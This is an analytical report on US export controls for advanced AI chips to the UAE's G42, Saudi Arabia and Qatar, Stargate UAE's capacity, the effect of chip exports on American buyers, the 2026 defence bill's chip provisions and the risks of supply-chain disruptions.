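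G42 gave up its Chinese equipment and investments in 2024, CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies* reports. That April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 moved computing work onto Microsoft's cloud and that Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. Microsoft also said that a binding agreement with the American and Emirati governments backed the deal. Around the same time, G42 promised members of Congress that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its holdings in Chinese companies, according to *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit.

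None of this gave G42 the right to import advanced chips in bulk. That took another year and a half of negotiation.

### The 2025 framework and the first 35,000 chips

On 15 May 2025 Trump and the UAE's president attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as part of a new framework between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. G42 was to lead a consortium with American partners and start with a 1-gigawatt data centre. The partnership allowed for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, according to The Next Web.

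The framework did not license any shipments, so BIS still required a licence for each sale of advanced chips to the UAE. It approved American companies first, and Microsoft and Oracle got permission to use the chips in Emirati projects while G42 was still waiting. Smith said in early November that Microsoft had to satisfy "very strict conditions".

Later that month the Commerce Department approved G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to each buy chips with the computing power of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department did not publish in detail. People familiar with the wider agreements told Bloomberg that these included terms to stop the technology reaching hostile countries.

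"35,000 GB300s" could mean 35,000 GPUs or 35,000 two-GPU superchips. The price suggests that the figure counts GPUs. Qazinform's *U.S. approves AI chip exports to Saudi and UAE tech firms* values the 35,000 units at about $1 billion, or roughly $29,000 each. That is below Epoch AI's estimate of $38,000 to $49,000 for one B300, and far too low for two of them with a Grace processor. If the figure counts GPUs, the approval gave G42 7% of what the partnership allowed in a year.

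G42 then agreed to let the US government monitor how customers used the chips. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing that the company would build a "common operating picture" of its data centres. US officials would use it to confirm that nobody was using G42's UAE clusters in ways that broke US export rules.

The first batch of chips had reached the UAE by 9 May 2026, when the country's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced its arrival. He said more shipments were on the way, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

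### What the July 2026 rule changed

BIS sorts countries into groups and applies different export rules to each. Until July the UAE was in group D:4, which covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and BIS enforced its licence requirement for advanced chips on everyone there. On 10 July BIS moved the UAE to group A:5, which includes South Korea, India and many European countries. That change alone would have let almost any buyer in the UAE import advanced chips without a licence, so BIS kept a separate licence requirement for the UAE and exempted only the buyers on a new list.

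The exemption applies when the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the list. The Federal Register text sorts buyers as follows.

| Buyer in the UAE | Licence for advanced chips? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | None |
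| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | – |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies and government contractors | Yes | – |

BIS set no limit on the number of chips that listed buyers may receive, and said their access would not compromise the building of data centres in the US. The agencies and the American companies also get easier access to other controlled goods, such as thermal cameras for data-centre security, but G42 and Core42 do not.

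BIS promised to review MGX's transactions favourably only in the introduction to its rule, not in the regulation itself, so officials still have to review each one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. November's remote-access rule kept the licence requirement for the UAE and the exception for listed buyers, according to Holland & Knight.

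The war with Iran seems to have helped the UAE's case. BIS cited the country's role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and its status since 2024 as a US Major Defense Partner. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began, according to The Next Web.

### What would make G42 a US company?

BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply to keep their approval. It did not define "U.S. companies". Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes it to mean having a US headquarters. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) lists other possibilities, from incorporating in a US state to selling a majority stake to a US company. G42 might also put its most sensitive operations in a separate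 unit under US control. Export-control lawyers told EnterpriseAM they had never seen such a condition.

The condition is also in the introduction rather than the regulation, which provides only that the approval "shall automatically expire" on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice. Read literally, the regulation would require G42 to get a decision from BIS even if it had become American by then. G42 could also keep its approval without changing owners, because it can apply through the same process as any other company. If BIS keeps to its timetable, an application made by 2 March would get an answer by the deadline.

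Bloomberg reported on 4 September that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already had substantial ties to the US through its partners, shareholders and American subsidiaries, and would comply with all applicable requirements.

A sale would hurt G42's business. G42 offers governments "sovereign AI", meaning they can use its computing power while keeping legal and political control over their work. American law lets investigators with a warrant demand data from US companies wherever the companies store it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that US ownership would "fatally compromise" that pitch.

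Washington's motive for the deadline is unclear. The deadline lets officials withdraw access if chips start leaking to China, and it gives them something to trade in talks about the UAE's promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the US. Officials may also want American ownership, since the Trump administration has taken a stake in Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel. But they probably weren't set on it, because they offered G42 a way to renew without it.

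June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM for *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) that she expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its approval rather than restructure the companies. The UAE has some bargaining power because Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake own shares in G42, and MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

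If the approval did lapse, Stargate UAE could probably still get chips, because OpenAI and Oracle are on the list with no end date. The lapse would affect the chips that G42 and Core42 buy for themselves. They have partly hedged against this by building in the US, where the chips don't have to be exported. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. Together, the two sites could power roughly 35,000 GB300s.

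### Who builds and uses Stargate UAE?

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt campus covering about 26 square kilometres, though people often use the names of the two interchangeably. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) notes that the rest of the campus is still only planned.

G42 is building Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. When the partners announced it in May 2025, they said OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Khazna Data Centers, an Emirati developer, is putting up the buildings and will hand them over to the customers who use the computing power. Khazna is not on BIS's list, but that shouldn't matter as long as it supplies only the buildings and power, and a company on the list receives the chips.

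The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said in January 2026 that Stargate UAE would cost more than $30 billion, about 50% more than early forecasts. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, gives this as the cost of a 5-gigawatt Stargate, but it can only be the cost of the first gigawatt. A gigawatt of site power would run about 5,000 GB300 racks, which would cost $18.5 to $20 billion at the rumoured price. Racks for 5 gigawatts would cost more than $90 billion, excluding buildings.

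Electricity is easier to arrange in the UAE than in Texas or New Mexico, because state-backed companies plan the country's power plants, transmission lines and much of the new demand together. But at full load Stargate UAE would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres did in 2025, and the full campus would raise national consumption by a quarter. A new solar and battery project due in 2027 should supply about a gigawatt around the clock, and a new gas plant at Al Dhafra, intended for data centres, should supply about another gigawatt.

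Al Otaiba said in May that the first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon". In August Greg Jasmin, Khazna's chief commercial officer, said workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment inside. Khazna still expected to hand them over in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). The first chips to arrive had therefore probably gone into storage or another data centre. In late October The National said it was unclear how far the first phase had got. By early December nobody had publicly confirmed that any of the 200 megawatts was running.

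The design of the later phases may also change. After Iran threatened the site, the UAE began planning several smaller, hardened sites in place of the single campus, according to a Reuters report cited in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026).

### How much of the first phase could 35,000 chips fill?

If "200 megawatts" refers to the computing load, the first phase of Stargate UAE has room for roughly 100,000 B300s. That many GPUs would fill about 1,390 NVL72 racks, which would draw about 195 megawatts at 140 kilowatts each (Lenovo's figure is 135). The 35,000 GPUs that the US approved for G42 would then fill about a third of the first phase.

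If the 200 megawatts also has to power cooling and other equipment, each rack needs about 200 kilowatts in total, so the phase can support only 1,000 racks, or 72,000 GPUs. G42's 35,000 would then be nearly half of the total.

Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts online. On either reading, the chips approved for G42 in November 2025 would not have been enough to do that. The rest would have to come from partners with their own permissions, such as Oracle, or from purchases after the July rule removed the limit.

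The same arithmetic makes the other Gulf approvals comparable if every chip is counted as a B300 in a GB300 rack, although later deliveries will probably include Rubin chips, which draw more power.

| Allowance | Chips | Racks | Computing load | Whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42, November 2025 | 35,000 | 486 | 68 MW | 97 MW |
| Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 | 486 | 68 MW | 97 MW |
| QAI, through 2028 | 100,000 | 1,389 | 194 MW | 278 MW |
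| US-run data centres in Qatar, through 2028 | 200,000 | 2,778 | 389 MW | 556 MW |
| US-UAE partnership, each year | 500,000 | 6,944 | 972 MW | 1,389 MW |

A single year's chips under the partnership would more than fill Stargate UAE.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Humain is part of Saudi Arabia's effort to build an AI industry, and the country's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, backs it. When the US approved the sale of 35,000 chips to Humain in November 2025, the company announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI. Those chips would use only a seventh to a fifth of the site's capacity.

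Humain and G42 started with the same allowance, but G42 now has much broader access. Saudi Arabia still relies on a licence, which Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, and Park told EnterpriseAM that it "may be ephemeral". She attributes the difference mainly to defence ties and enforcement. The UAE is a Major Defense Partner, a status only India shares, while Saudi Arabia is a Major Non-NATO Ally. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to combat smuggling, and it is unclear whether Saudi Arabia has a similar arrangement. The UAE also agreed its framework six months before Saudi Arabia did, although Park gives this less weight.

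Links with China do not explain the gap well. Humain has promised not to buy Huawei equipment, but Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023. Emirati state funds still invest in China.

Of the allowances with published numbers, Qatar's is the largest. On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) set out a plan to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The deal sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance.

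The Wall Street Journal compares Qatar's 300,000 chips with the 35,000 each that the US approved for Saudi Arabia and the UAE in 2025. The UAE figure is out of date because the country's listed buyers no longer have a limit. QAI can buy nearly three times as many chips as Humain, but it shares Qatar's total with American operators, which get twice as many as QAI.

The UAE's terms look like an exception for now. Morgan Lewis expected the UAE rule to become the template for other Gulf countries, but Qatar's deal four months later gave it a capped number of chips over a fixed period, and the department spoke of authorising exports rather than dropping the licence requirement.

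### The objections to selling chips to the Gulf

**Renting to Chinese companies.** After the July rule came out, Mattone (2026) reported in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics fear Gulf data centres will rent American chips to China. BIS set no specific limit on renting in that rule, but the remote-access rule has covered the gap since November, including for listed buyers. Its threshold, about 200 B300s, is 0.6% of G42's original allowance.

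G42 also has its monitoring system, which Helberg called "unprecedented". He suggested extending it to other members of Pax Silica, a US-led technology coalition. The system is better than a promise because it lets American officials check for themselves. But Helberg described it as covering the clusters G42 owns in the UAE, so other owners' data centres would need their own checks. It is not publicly known how well the system identifies a Chinese company that rents through a subsidiary or a middleman.

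G42's supporters say it has given up its old links with China. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough checks, the company had cut those ties. Al Otaiba said in May that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. G42 has also stressed its record as an operator, with computing sites in Abu Dhabi, France and several American states.

The remaining doubts concern G42's owners more than its equipment. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi wealth fund with a stake in G42, still invests in China. BIS's buyer-by-buyer list addresses part of this problem, because G42's place on it does not let Mubadala import advanced chips without a licence. But the list does not stop a G42 shareholder from also having interests in China.

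The administration argues that selling to the Gulf helps the US. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said in January that the US needed trusted partners that could supply gigawatts of power and run AI on American technology, according to a G42 press release that AAP published as *U.S. AI Advisor Sacks Highlights UAE and G42 as Critical Partners*. On this view, turning the UAE away would deprive American companies of a large site with plenty of power.

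Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, for $500 million shortly before Trump returned to office in January 2025. The first chip approvals followed later that year, and Democrats in Congress have asked whether the money influenced them.

Helberg rejected the suggestion at the February hearing, saying the UAE could have obtained the technology anyway because the US wants to export AI chips. The other Gulf deals partly support him. Humain got the same allowance as G42 in the same week, and Qatar later got a larger one, so the administration was willing to sell to the region. These deals do less to explain why only the UAE got licence-free access. Defence ties are a plausible reason, but they don't rule out the influence that Democrats suspect. No investigation has found improper conduct.

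Democrats said before the November elections that they would investigate the purchase if they won control of Congress. They won both houses and take over in January, three months before G42's approval expires. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts this will reverse the policy, because American cloud companies now have too much invested in the Gulf.

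## Does a chip sold abroad leave a US buyer with one fewer?

Critics of selling chips to China and the Gulf also say that these sales leave American buyers short. They do if the exported chip used a component that limits how many chips the industry can make and that could have gone into a chip for an American buyer. In late 2026 that component is most likely to be HBM, although packaging and 3-nanometre wafers are scarce too. If the factories had parts and time to spare, they could make an extra chip for the foreign customer without leaving a US buyer with one fewer.

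A chip sold abroad rarely leaves US buyers with exactly one fewer, because GPUs hold different amounts of memory. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in early November hold 141 GB each, or 84.6 million GB in total. A B300 holds 288 GB, so the same memory would fill about 290,000 B300s, roughly one for every two H200s. Those B300s would also need almost the same amount of processor silicon, since an H200 has one large 4-nanometre die and a B300 has two. But they would have nearly twice the total processing performance (TPP) of the H200s, so US buyers could lose more computing power than China gained.

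The table applies the same conversion to other exports and compares them with Nvidia's sales in autumn 2026, estimated earlier at 590,000 to 800,000 GPUs a month. It shows the maximum number of B300s that other buyers could lose to each export, because it assumes that memory is the only limit on production and that all the memory in the exported chips could have gone into B300s.

| Export | GPUs | B300s with the same memory | Days of Nvidia's sales |
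|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's reported China sales, quarter to 25 October 2026 | About 89,000 H200s | 44,000 | About 2 |
| H200s reportedly in Hong Kong | 600,000 H200s | 290,000 | 11–15 |
| Chinese orders for 2026 beyond Nvidia's stock | 1.3 million H200s | 640,000 | 24–33 |
| G42's first approval | 35,000 B300s | 35,000 | Under 2 |
| Qatar's allowance through 2028 | 300,000, counted as B300s | 300,000 | 11–15 |
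| US-UAE partnership, each year | 500,000, counted as B300s | 500,000 | 19–26 |

### The H200s already in stock

Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025). An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that licensed sales to China would have "no impact on our ability to supply customers in the United States".

Exporting these H200s probably did not reduce the supply of Blackwell chips for the American companies waiting for them. TSMC had already attached the H200s' memory, and nobody could usefully remove it, so the exports used none of the memory available in 2026. Any loss to American buyers came when TSMC made the chips. Epoch AI assumes that 63% of the stock, or about 440,000 chips, was finished in the second half of 2025, just as memory was becoming very scarce. The memory in those chips would have been enough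 for about 216,000 B300s.

Even that probably overstates the loss. TSMC packages the H200 with the older version of CoWoS, which was easier to get in mid-2025 than the version Blackwell needs. Without more Blackwell packaging, some of the memory would have had to wait. The H200's memory stacks were also too small for a B300. An H200 has six stacks of about 24 GB, a B300 has eight of 36 GB, and a maker cannot add layers to a finished stack. The B200 also uses 24 GB stacks, but it needs the same scarce packaging as the B300.

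American buyers therefore also gain nothing when Beijing turns the chips away, because the H200s in Hong Kong have taken up the same memory supply whether or not a Chinese company uses them.

American buyers could still lose the H200s themselves. Most large American customers had moved on to Blackwell by the end of 2025, but Oracle got higher rents for old GPUs in 2026, which suggests that somebody in the US would have taken Hopper chips at the right price. Nvidia also had good reason to look for a buyer abroad. Epoch AI estimates that the components in an H200 cost $3,480, so the parts for the whole stock cost Nvidia about $2.4 billion. At the $27,000 per chip that Reuters reported as the price in China, the stock would sell for nearly $19 billion.

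### New H200s made for China

Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, so Nvidia would have needed to make another 1.3 million to fill the orders. One source said Nvidia had asked TSMC to make more, with work due to begin in the second quarter of 2026. The sources did not know how many chips Nvidia wanted, and TSMC declined to comment.

The strongest argument against selling H200s to China is that each new one is made on the same 4-nanometre process as Blackwell and uses HBM that could have gone into other chips. The H200 uses older packaging, but the memory for 1.3 million of them would supply roughly a month of Nvidia's GPU production.

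So far the need for new chips has been small. BIS licensed 879,868 chips, including AMD's, which is at most 180,000 more than Nvidia had in stock. Fewer chips than that reached China, so Nvidia could have supplied all of them without making any new H200s.

New chips might also have arrived too late. In July 2025 Nvidia ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC on top of the 600,000 to 700,000 it already had, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand*. Huang had said that month that restarting the H20's supply chain would take nine months. If the H200 took as long, production started in the second quarter of 2026 would have delivered its first chips in early 2027, after Nvidia had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China.

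### Blackwell and Rubin racks for the Gulf

Racks for Abu Dhabi use the same memory, packaging and processor dies as racks for Texas. The reasons an H200 export might not reduce supply for other buyers don't apply here, so a Blackwell or Rubin GPU that goes to the Gulf is one that Nvidia could have sold to somebody else.

Nvidia has implied to investors that chips sold abroad leave fewer for other buyers. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said on 17 November that Nvidia expected to keep performing strongly despite new export controls because demand was "far exceeding supply" (NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*). Her reasoning holds only if other customers take the chips that Nvidia can no longer ship to Southeast Asia. By the same reasoning, each new chip that Nvidia does ship abroad leaves another customer waiting. This is consistent with what Nvidia told Reuters about the H200,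 as long as the H200s come from stock.

A chip sold to the Gulf may go to an American company, and the customer who has to wait as a result may not be American. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate Stargate UAE, and American companies will run the data centres that get two-thirds of Qatar's allowance. If OpenAI trains a model in Abu Dhabi, an American company is using the chips, even though they are abroad. If those chips count as part of the US supply, the US loses only the chips that Gulf companies buy for themselves. The published allowances for G42, Humain and QAI add up to 170,000 GPUs, or about a week of Nvidia's sales. But G42 has had no limit since July, so its total could grow well beyond its original allowance of 35,000.

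Supporters of the Gulf sales also point out that American sites are short of power. If an American company's building is six months late, a shipment to Abu Dhabi doesn't deprive that company of chips it could use in the meantime. The argument is good for a single site but weaker for the country as a whole, because the data centres that Rystad Energy expects the US to add each year could house most of Nvidia's current output. Some of that space will go to other companies' chips and to ordinary servers, but for now another American site is likely to be ready for a rack that the first one can't use. The first phase of Stargate UAE is not known to be running either.

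### What more sales to China would do to the US lead

*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, October 2025), from the Institute for Progress, contains the most detailed public model of the effect. It examines the B30A, a chip that Nvidia was reportedly developing for the Chinese market. The B30A would have had one processor die and four HBM stacks, half as many of each as a B300, and sold for about half the price. Two B30As would therefore use the same parts as one B300, and Nvidia could switch production between the two chips as demand changed.

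Adamson and colleagues estimated how much new computing power each country would get in 2026, counted in B300s. They assumed that American companies would make 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Chinese companies 167,000. The US would get three-quarters of the American chips that did not go to China, and its partners would get the rest. If no chips were sold or smuggled to China, the US would get 5.17 million, 31 times as much as China.

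They tested each policy under two assumptions about supply. In one, factories make extra chips for China and other customers lose nothing. In the other, output is fixed, and every chip for China comes out of what the US and its partners would have bought, in proportion to their shares.

| Policy | Share of American chips that China buys if output is fixed | US lead if output can grow | US lead if output is fixed |
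|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 0% | 31× | 31× |
| Ban, with smuggling | 4% | 11.7× | 11.2× |
| Nvidia sells 26% of its chips to China | 16% | 4.0× | 3.3× |
| Nvidia sells 45% of its chips to China | 28% | 2.4× | 1.7× |
| All American designers sell 45% to China | 45% | 1.6× | China leads, 1.1× |

The last two columns are fairly close. In the third row, China's additional chips cut the US lead from 31 to 4.0, and fixed output cuts it further, to 3.3. Someone who thinks that factories could easily make more chips could therefore still accept most of the paper's case against the sales. Fixed output matters more to American buyers than this small difference suggests, because in the third row it leaves them with about 16% fewer chips, or over 800,000 B300s.

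"Fixed output" also covers two different problems. One is that factories can't make more chips. The other is that Chinese companies with their own chips would stop renting from American cloud companies, which would then buy fewer chips because they had lost customers, not because of a shortage. The assumption that everyone loses in proportion is also doubtful, because customers with early bookings and long contracts would probably get their chips on time while smaller buyers waited.

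Mathur reports that the Trump administration turned down Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips to China, so none of the sales scenarios happened. But the same calculation works for the H200. The roughly 89,000 H200s that Nvidia may have sold in the quarter to October have the computing power of about 23,500 B300s, which would reduce the 31-fold lead to about 27-fold. If every chip that BIS licensed had arrived, the lead would be about 13-fold. Smuggling at the 4% that Adamson and colleagues assumed would bring China about 276,000 B300-equivalents in a year, more than the roughly 232,000 from all the licensed chips.

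### Could Nvidia prove that no American order was late?

The January 2026 BIS rule requires an exporter to promise, with supporting data, that a sale to China will not delay American orders for its advanced chips or take foundry capacity from American users.

The foundry promise does not cover memory, because memory plants are not foundries. An exporter could keep that promise and still buy HBM that would otherwise have gone into American chips. The promise about delays covers late orders whatever the cause, including a memory shortage, but only for the exporter's own products. If Nvidia bought so much HBM for H200s that AMD ran short, neither promise would protect AMD's American customers.

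The rule does not define a normal lead time either. Suppose American customers usually wait nine months for a Blackwell rack but would wait eight without the Chinese sales. On a loose reading, Nvidia would have delayed nobody, because the orders would still arrive on schedule. On a strict reading, almost any newly made chip for China delays some American order while demand far exceeds supply.

This is much easier to check for chips already in stock. Nvidia could show BIS when TSMC made them, then offer them to American customers at the price Chinese customers would pay. If no American customer wanted them, exporting them would not leave US buyers with fewer chips.

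For new chips, BIS would need the promised and actual delivery dates of American orders, and records from TSMC and the memory makers of which products used their capacity. It would then have to estimate when those orders would have arrived without the Chinese sale, which no company's records can show directly. BIS says it will routinely check the promises by any method it deems appropriate. IAPS doubts that it can, because the companies with the best information have little reason to share it. A foundry gains nothing by reporting how it divides its capacity. An American company whose order is late has a reason to complain, but it would have to prove that a Chinese sale caused the delay, and it may not want to upset its GPU supplier.

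The separate cap on exports does not solve this problem. The cap depends on all past sales of the chip in the US, so Nvidia could export hundreds of thousands of H200s in a quarter when it sold none there.

The UAE's listed buyers need no licence, so nobody has to make either promise about their chips.

### Giving American buyers first refusal

The GAIN AI Act would have dealt with the problem more directly by giving American companies the first chance to buy AI chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed it, and members of both parties supported adding it to the annual defence bill in 2025. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Nvidia led the lobbying against it, with White House support, and Congress removed it from the bill.

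Accounts differ on which foreign buyers the requirement covers. Eastland describes it as putting American companies ahead of China, while Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes a requirement to serve American firms before selling chips overseas, which could have affected the Gulf too.

The big advantage of first refusal over the January rule is that BIS would not have to guess what American buyers want, because their orders would show it. But in a shortage, those buyers might want every chip available, and a strict rule could then work as a ban on exports to every country it covered, including allies. Over-ordering would also make American demand look larger than it is.

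Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that American companies should get the most advanced chips. Banks asked why Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, and reminded him that he had called it "detrimental" to the US. Huang said he did not remember saying that and did not know the details of the bill. His principle is easier to accept than the bill because it covers only the most advanced chips, so Nvidia could follow it and still sell H200s to China.

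### The chip provisions in the 2026 defence bill

On the day of Huang's hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to let three other chip bills into the final version of this year's defence bill. Eastland reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval needed. By 4 December Congress had not published or passed the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

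The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and its rivals from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against Chinese companies using advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips or monitor stocks of them abroad.

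None of the three, as described before publication, gives American buyers priority. The ban on selling Blackwell chips would free few chips for Americans, because BIS already presumes it will refuse such sales. The ban would mainly make that policy harder for this administration or a later one to reverse. President Trump has said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips. The House committee's version of the bill, which passed 42 to 2 in January, would have let Congress block individual licences for weaker chips, but it did not ban the H200.

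The provisions on foreign data centres could do more for American supply. Chinese companies have been renting Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, and those chips use the same scarce parts as the ones sold to US buyers. By the earlier estimates, all the chips Chinese companies rent have the computing power of about 185,000 B300s, or seven to ten days of Nvidia's sales. The November remote-access rule already restricts these rentals, so the bill would write into law limits that BIS could otherwise relax.

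The White House helped write the provisions on foreign data centres but had not endorsed the three bills by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had publicly opposed the AI Overwatch Act in January.

A former congressman argues against all three in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He voted in 1998 to put satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and says foreign companies responded by building satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

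The comparison has some force, but Huawei is short of memory, and he doesn't say that the foreign satellite makers faced any shortage. At the five- to eightfold gap in power that the Hudson Institute reported, 572,000 Huawei chips would equal about 70,000 to 115,000 B300s, less than a week of Nvidia's sales. His warning would be more persuasive once chips were plentiful, because losing Chinese customers would then reduce Nvidia's sales, and selling to China would no longer leave American buyers with fewer chips.

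## What happens if one link in the chain stops?

If a memory plant or a packaging line stopped, AI data centres already in use would keep running, and racks on their way to customers would still arrive. The shortage would affect new data centres some months later. At the sales rate of autumn 2026, each month without new Nvidia GPUs would cut supply by 590,000 to 800,000. Most of the plants were already running near capacity, so they would struggle to make up the shortfall afterwards.

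### How long would a replacement take?

The table ranks the links by how long it would take to build the same capacity elsewhere. The times are rough estimates based on recent projects.

| Link | Second source | Time to build a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | None for the machines that print the finest patterns | Many years, if possible at all |
| TSMC's processor plants in Taiwan | TSMC in Arizona for Blackwell, none yet for Rubin | Four to five years |
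| HBM plants in South Korea | Micron | Two to four years |
| CoWoS packaging in Taiwan | ASE and Amkor, and Intel for some designs | One to three years |
| Data-centre buildings | Many developers and sites | One to two years |
| Rack assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others, in several countries | Months |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A stoppage there would take time to affect chip production, because the machines already in TSMC's plants would keep working as long as they had spare parts and service engineers. When the equipment supplier Hanmi withdrew its engineers from SK hynix in 2025, analysts estimated that the memory maker could manage for weeks or months without them.

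TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and started volume production there at the end of 2024, so a processor plant that stopped could take years to replace. Samsung also makes advanced processors for other companies, and Moon (2026), in *Why TSMC’s capacity crunch opens the door for Samsung’s foundry*, sees TSMC's shortage of capacity as an opening for Samsung. But Nvidia would have to redesign a GPU for Samsung's process and test it again before Samsung could make it.

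Memory suppliers are easier to switch in principle, because Nvidia has qualified all three HBM makers for Rubin. If SK hynix stopped, Nvidia could turn to Samsung for more stacks, but the other makers have sold out too. SK hynix and Samsung make their HBM in South Korea and took about 83% of world HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If both stopped, Micron could not come close to replacing them.

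Packaging capacity can grow faster. TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS output in 2025, but it already had the buildings and experienced staff, and some packaging machines now take up to eight months to arrive. The loss of an assembler or a data centre would be easier to work around. Nvidia could send GPUs to another assembler within months, and racks meant for a destroyed data centre could go to another with spare power.

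### When would data centres notice?

If all HBM deliveries to TSMC stopped on 1 January 2027, Nvidia's stock would let TSMC keep packaging GPUs until the end of January. This estimate is based on January 2026, when Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials, about half of it HBM. Nvidia used roughly $24 billion of HBM in 2025 (69% of a $35 billion market), so that stock would have lasted about four weeks. A GPU goes on sale about eight weeks after packaging starts, so Nvidia's sales would begin to fall in late March. Oracle took about three months to turn the first racks at Abilene into a working data hall. At that pace, new halls would start to run short of GPUs in late June, almost six months after deliveries stopped.

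The same method gives these dates for the other links:

| What stops on 1 January | Nvidia's sales fall from | New data halls run short from |
|---|---|---|
| Rack assembly | January | April |
| CoWoS packaging | Late February at the latest | Late May at the latest |
| Processor wafers | Mid-March | Mid-June |
| HBM deliveries | Late March | Late June |

A packaging stoppage cuts GPU supply sooner than a memory stoppage does, because GPUs already on the packaging line are left unfinished and stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can't be used without machines to attach it.

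Nvidia's four-week stock of memory would probably run out sooner now. HBM sales nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the same stock would last about two weeks unless Nvidia has added to it. If only SK hynix stopped, and it supplied half of Nvidia's memory, the stock would last twice as long. Nvidia also had $8.8 billion of finished products in January, which would delay the fall in sales, but up to $2.4 billion of that was H200s, and most large American customers wanted newer chips.

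If an accident ruined the wafers in progress at TSMC, the first replacements would come out about three months after the machines restarted, because a processor wafer takes that long to make.

### Earthquakes

Taiwan has frequent earthquakes, which have so far interrupted TSMC's work for days at a time. On 27 December 2025 a quake of about magnitude 7 struck 32 km off the coast of Yilan, in the north-east. TSMC evacuated buildings at its Hsinchu site and reported that its safety systems were working normally, according to PhoneArena's *TSMC’s facilities hit by earthquake at Hsinchu science park in Taiwan*. A weaker quake in January 2025 did more damage because it was close to Tainan, where TSMC makes most of its Blackwell dies. TSMC put its losses from that quake at NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million) after insurance.

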